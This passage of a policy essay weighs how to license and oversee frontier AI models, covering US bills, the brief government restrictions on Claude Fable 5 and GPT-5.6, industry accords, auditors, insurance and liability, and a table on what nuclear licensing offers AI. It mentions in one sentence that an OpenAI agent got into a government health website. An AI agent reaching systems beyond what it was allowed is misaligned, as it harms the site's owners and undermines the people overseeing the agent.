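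Revenue is a worse basis than computation for deciding which new models to regulate. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of covered systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a model would have to earn $500 million in one year to be covered in the next. A new model has earned nothing, so the law would apparently not cover it in its first months. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

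### Who would judge the developer

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors called independent verification organizations. The Commerce Department would write rules for licensing these auditors, but AI developers would not need a license. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, notes that this draft also relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a release. The FRONTIER Act, however, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

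Private auditors could ease the shortage of government reviewers, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one. Auditors are also scarce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* supports independent audits but acknowledges that no private market for them exists yet. A regulator could assign the auditors and collect the fees, so an auditor doesn't lose business by finding faults.

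The obvious government reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate models on time.

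Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a proper evaluation takes 20 people one month. The office needs 50 evaluators to keep up. If it has 20, it can evaluate only two models in five. Under a one-month deadline, developers would release the other three without a finished evaluation. If they had to wait for approval instead, the queue would grow by 18 models a year.

The FDA began with a similar deadline. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Salvador recounts that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects.

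### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency would write a voluntary framework for testing them.

The administration soon used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, for 19 days. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations for two weeks at the government's request. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that officials had published neither criteria for the models nor a reason for choosing those organizations.

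In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the order an involuntary licensing system. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a license, and predicted that officials would therefore keep saying no. He also doubted they could write good requirements soon. Senior officials had fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball's essay carries a disclaimer that it doesn't give OpenAI's views.

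Ball was too pessimistic about the refusals, since both restrictions ended within three weeks, but his complaint about the requirements was more accurate. The administration finished its testing framework by the start of August but was still keeping it confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers don't have to publish the results of a review or even say whether they took part. By contrast, when the NRC turned down Oklo's reactor, the company knew which questions it had failed to answer and could apply again.

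Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might help hackers too. De Mooy accepts the need for a security review but wants the government to publish what triggers one. For decades, export rules for encryption similarly stated the key length above which a product needed permission, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

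Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a different defense, which is that the government does not yet have a real safety standard to hide. Its columnist thinks the reviews are useful mainly for giving officials an early look at new abilities, including some they might use for hacking. If he is right, the public should not treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

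### Voluntary commitments

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September relies on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. An independent committee of each board should also have met by then to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the accord doesn't include permits, a company can't lose one for missing these dates.

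Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares it with FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA is a promising model because it can fine brokers or ban them from the business, but the law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest if all goes well, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave, so the new body, like the nuclear industry's peer reviewers, may need a regulator's backing.

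Agreements between governments have the same weakness. In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration in which the companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories included Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or the governments of the United States and China, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

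### What new laws might require

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and several members want binding rules. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined a bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would let officials stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the outline, states could set stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

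The FRONTIER Act originally would have blocked many state rules, but Representative Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker ones. Her version would also add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump opposes rules that might slow the industry and could veto any of these bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers their scope and timing uncertain.

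Most of these bills would give officials an emergency power to stop a dangerous model but would not require developers to get permission before releasing one. Under a license, a developer has to show that its model is safe before release, whereas under an emergency power officials have to show that the model is dangerous, usually with less information than the developer has and perhaps after the harm has begun. An emergency power causes far less delay, though, and might be enough if most dangers come with some warning.

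The European Commission can already demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. On November 10, Australia announced plans for mandatory duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate there, and for a new regulator to enforce them. It had just finished reviewing how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the thresholds are still undecided.

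American states have concentrated on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers, but only Illinois's law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Objections to a license

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Training keeps getting cheaper, and capable models are already free to download. A government that wanted to stop unlicensed training would eventually have to watch everyone who owns enough computers to train a model.

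This is a strong argument against trying to keep an ability scarce forever. A license for the most expensive models can instead aim to delay the spread of a dangerous ability while people prepare for it. If open models are about three months behind the best ones, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, software companies would have about that long to use a licensed model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Such a delay helps defend against hacking but is much less useful against biological weapons, because a defense such as a vaccine can take longer to develop.

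Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies, and that a society relying on very few models would be more exposed to their shared faults. Ball fears that restricted releases would leave the best AI in the hands of those who already have money and political power, including the government. But a license need not restrict customers, since a regulator could examine five developers closely and then let them sell to anyone. The restrictions on GPT-5.6, by contrast, let the government choose who could use the model.

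The leading companies could also shape the license to keep rivals out. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*. But *Frontier AI Regulation* also warns against overregulation, and the case for licensing can be right even if it suits these companies. The risk will remain, because most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. A regulator could reduce it by applying the same requirements to established developers' new models as to a newcomer's first one.

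Delay also costs developers money because, as Ball points out, they earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait could cost a developer a sixth of that income. The loss would be smaller if every developer had to wait, because rival models would also arrive 30 days later. Unequal or unpredictable delays do the most damage, which is another reason to publish the requirements and the timetable.

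Foreign developers are the hardest problem, because no national license can stop people from downloading model weights published abroad. Politico reported that the American testing program would cover only the top models from American developers. A strict American license could therefore slow American companies while a Chinese developer published a model with similar abilities. Restrictions on chips may delay such a model, but preventing it would probably require an agreement with China.

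### Insurance and disclosure as alternatives

A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance, instead of vetting them itself. Insurers would then inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Officials would not have to decide how many developers to permit, because a company that could not find affordable insurance could not operate.

Liability backed by compulsory insurance works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $200 million. Compulsory insurance of $50 billion would add about $50 million a year in premiums, bringing the company's expected costs to about $250 million, a quarter of the expected harm.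 And no policy could compensate anyone for a catastrophe that killed most people.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something much worse, courts could add punitive damages for the uninsurable part of that risk. Developers would then have a reason to avoid near misses. The method works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe and judges can estimate how much worse each one could have been.

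Insurers may not want the business, either. They have few past claims to base prices on, and a fault shared by five developers' models could produce five huge claims at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Disclosure is easier to start with than licensing. A law can require developers to publish their safety plans, report accidents and protect employees who speak up, without delaying any model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a safety plan, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. If developers used a common template, outsiders could compare their plans more easily.

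A company can comply with a disclosure rule even if the plan it discloses is weak, and as with reactors, informing customers won't protect everyone else. Disclosure would still help a government prepare a minimum standard, because accident reports show which tests failed to predict trouble. Drug and reactor regulators had many years of such records before they wrote most of their current rules.

### What carries over from nuclear licensing

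Some parts of nuclear licensing would suit AI developers almost unchanged. Others would need a different form, and a few depend on facts about reactors that aren't true of AI models.

| Nuclear feature | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the company's quality checks and how it corrects faults | Carries over | The company lasts longer than its models, and its records show how it handles problems |
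| Permission needed before operation | Carries over | Release is a clear point at which to check a model, though the rule must also cover use inside the company |
| Graded permits | Carries over | A developer can start with a few users and limited connections |
| Fees that pay for reviewers | Carries over | The leading developers can afford them, but the regulator still has to find the experts |
| Approval before construction | Needs change | A training plan doesn't show what the model will be able to do, so approval should cover security and stopping points |
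| One design review for many copies | Needs change | Copies are identical, but updates and added tools can change what a model does |
| Certificates that last for decades | Needs change | Developers replace models within months, so approvals should be short or end after a major change |
| Published, detailed requirements | Needs change | Developers need to know the rules, but some tests must stay secret and all of them will need frequent revision |
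| Orders to shut down | Needs change | They work on a developer's own computers but not on weights that it has published |
| Numerical limits on accident frequency | Fails for now | Models have no stable failure rates, and attackers look for the rare failures |
| Distance from cities | Fails | A model can act anywhere its network connections reach |
| National control over who may build | Fails for published foreign models | People can download them without the developer ever applying for a permit |
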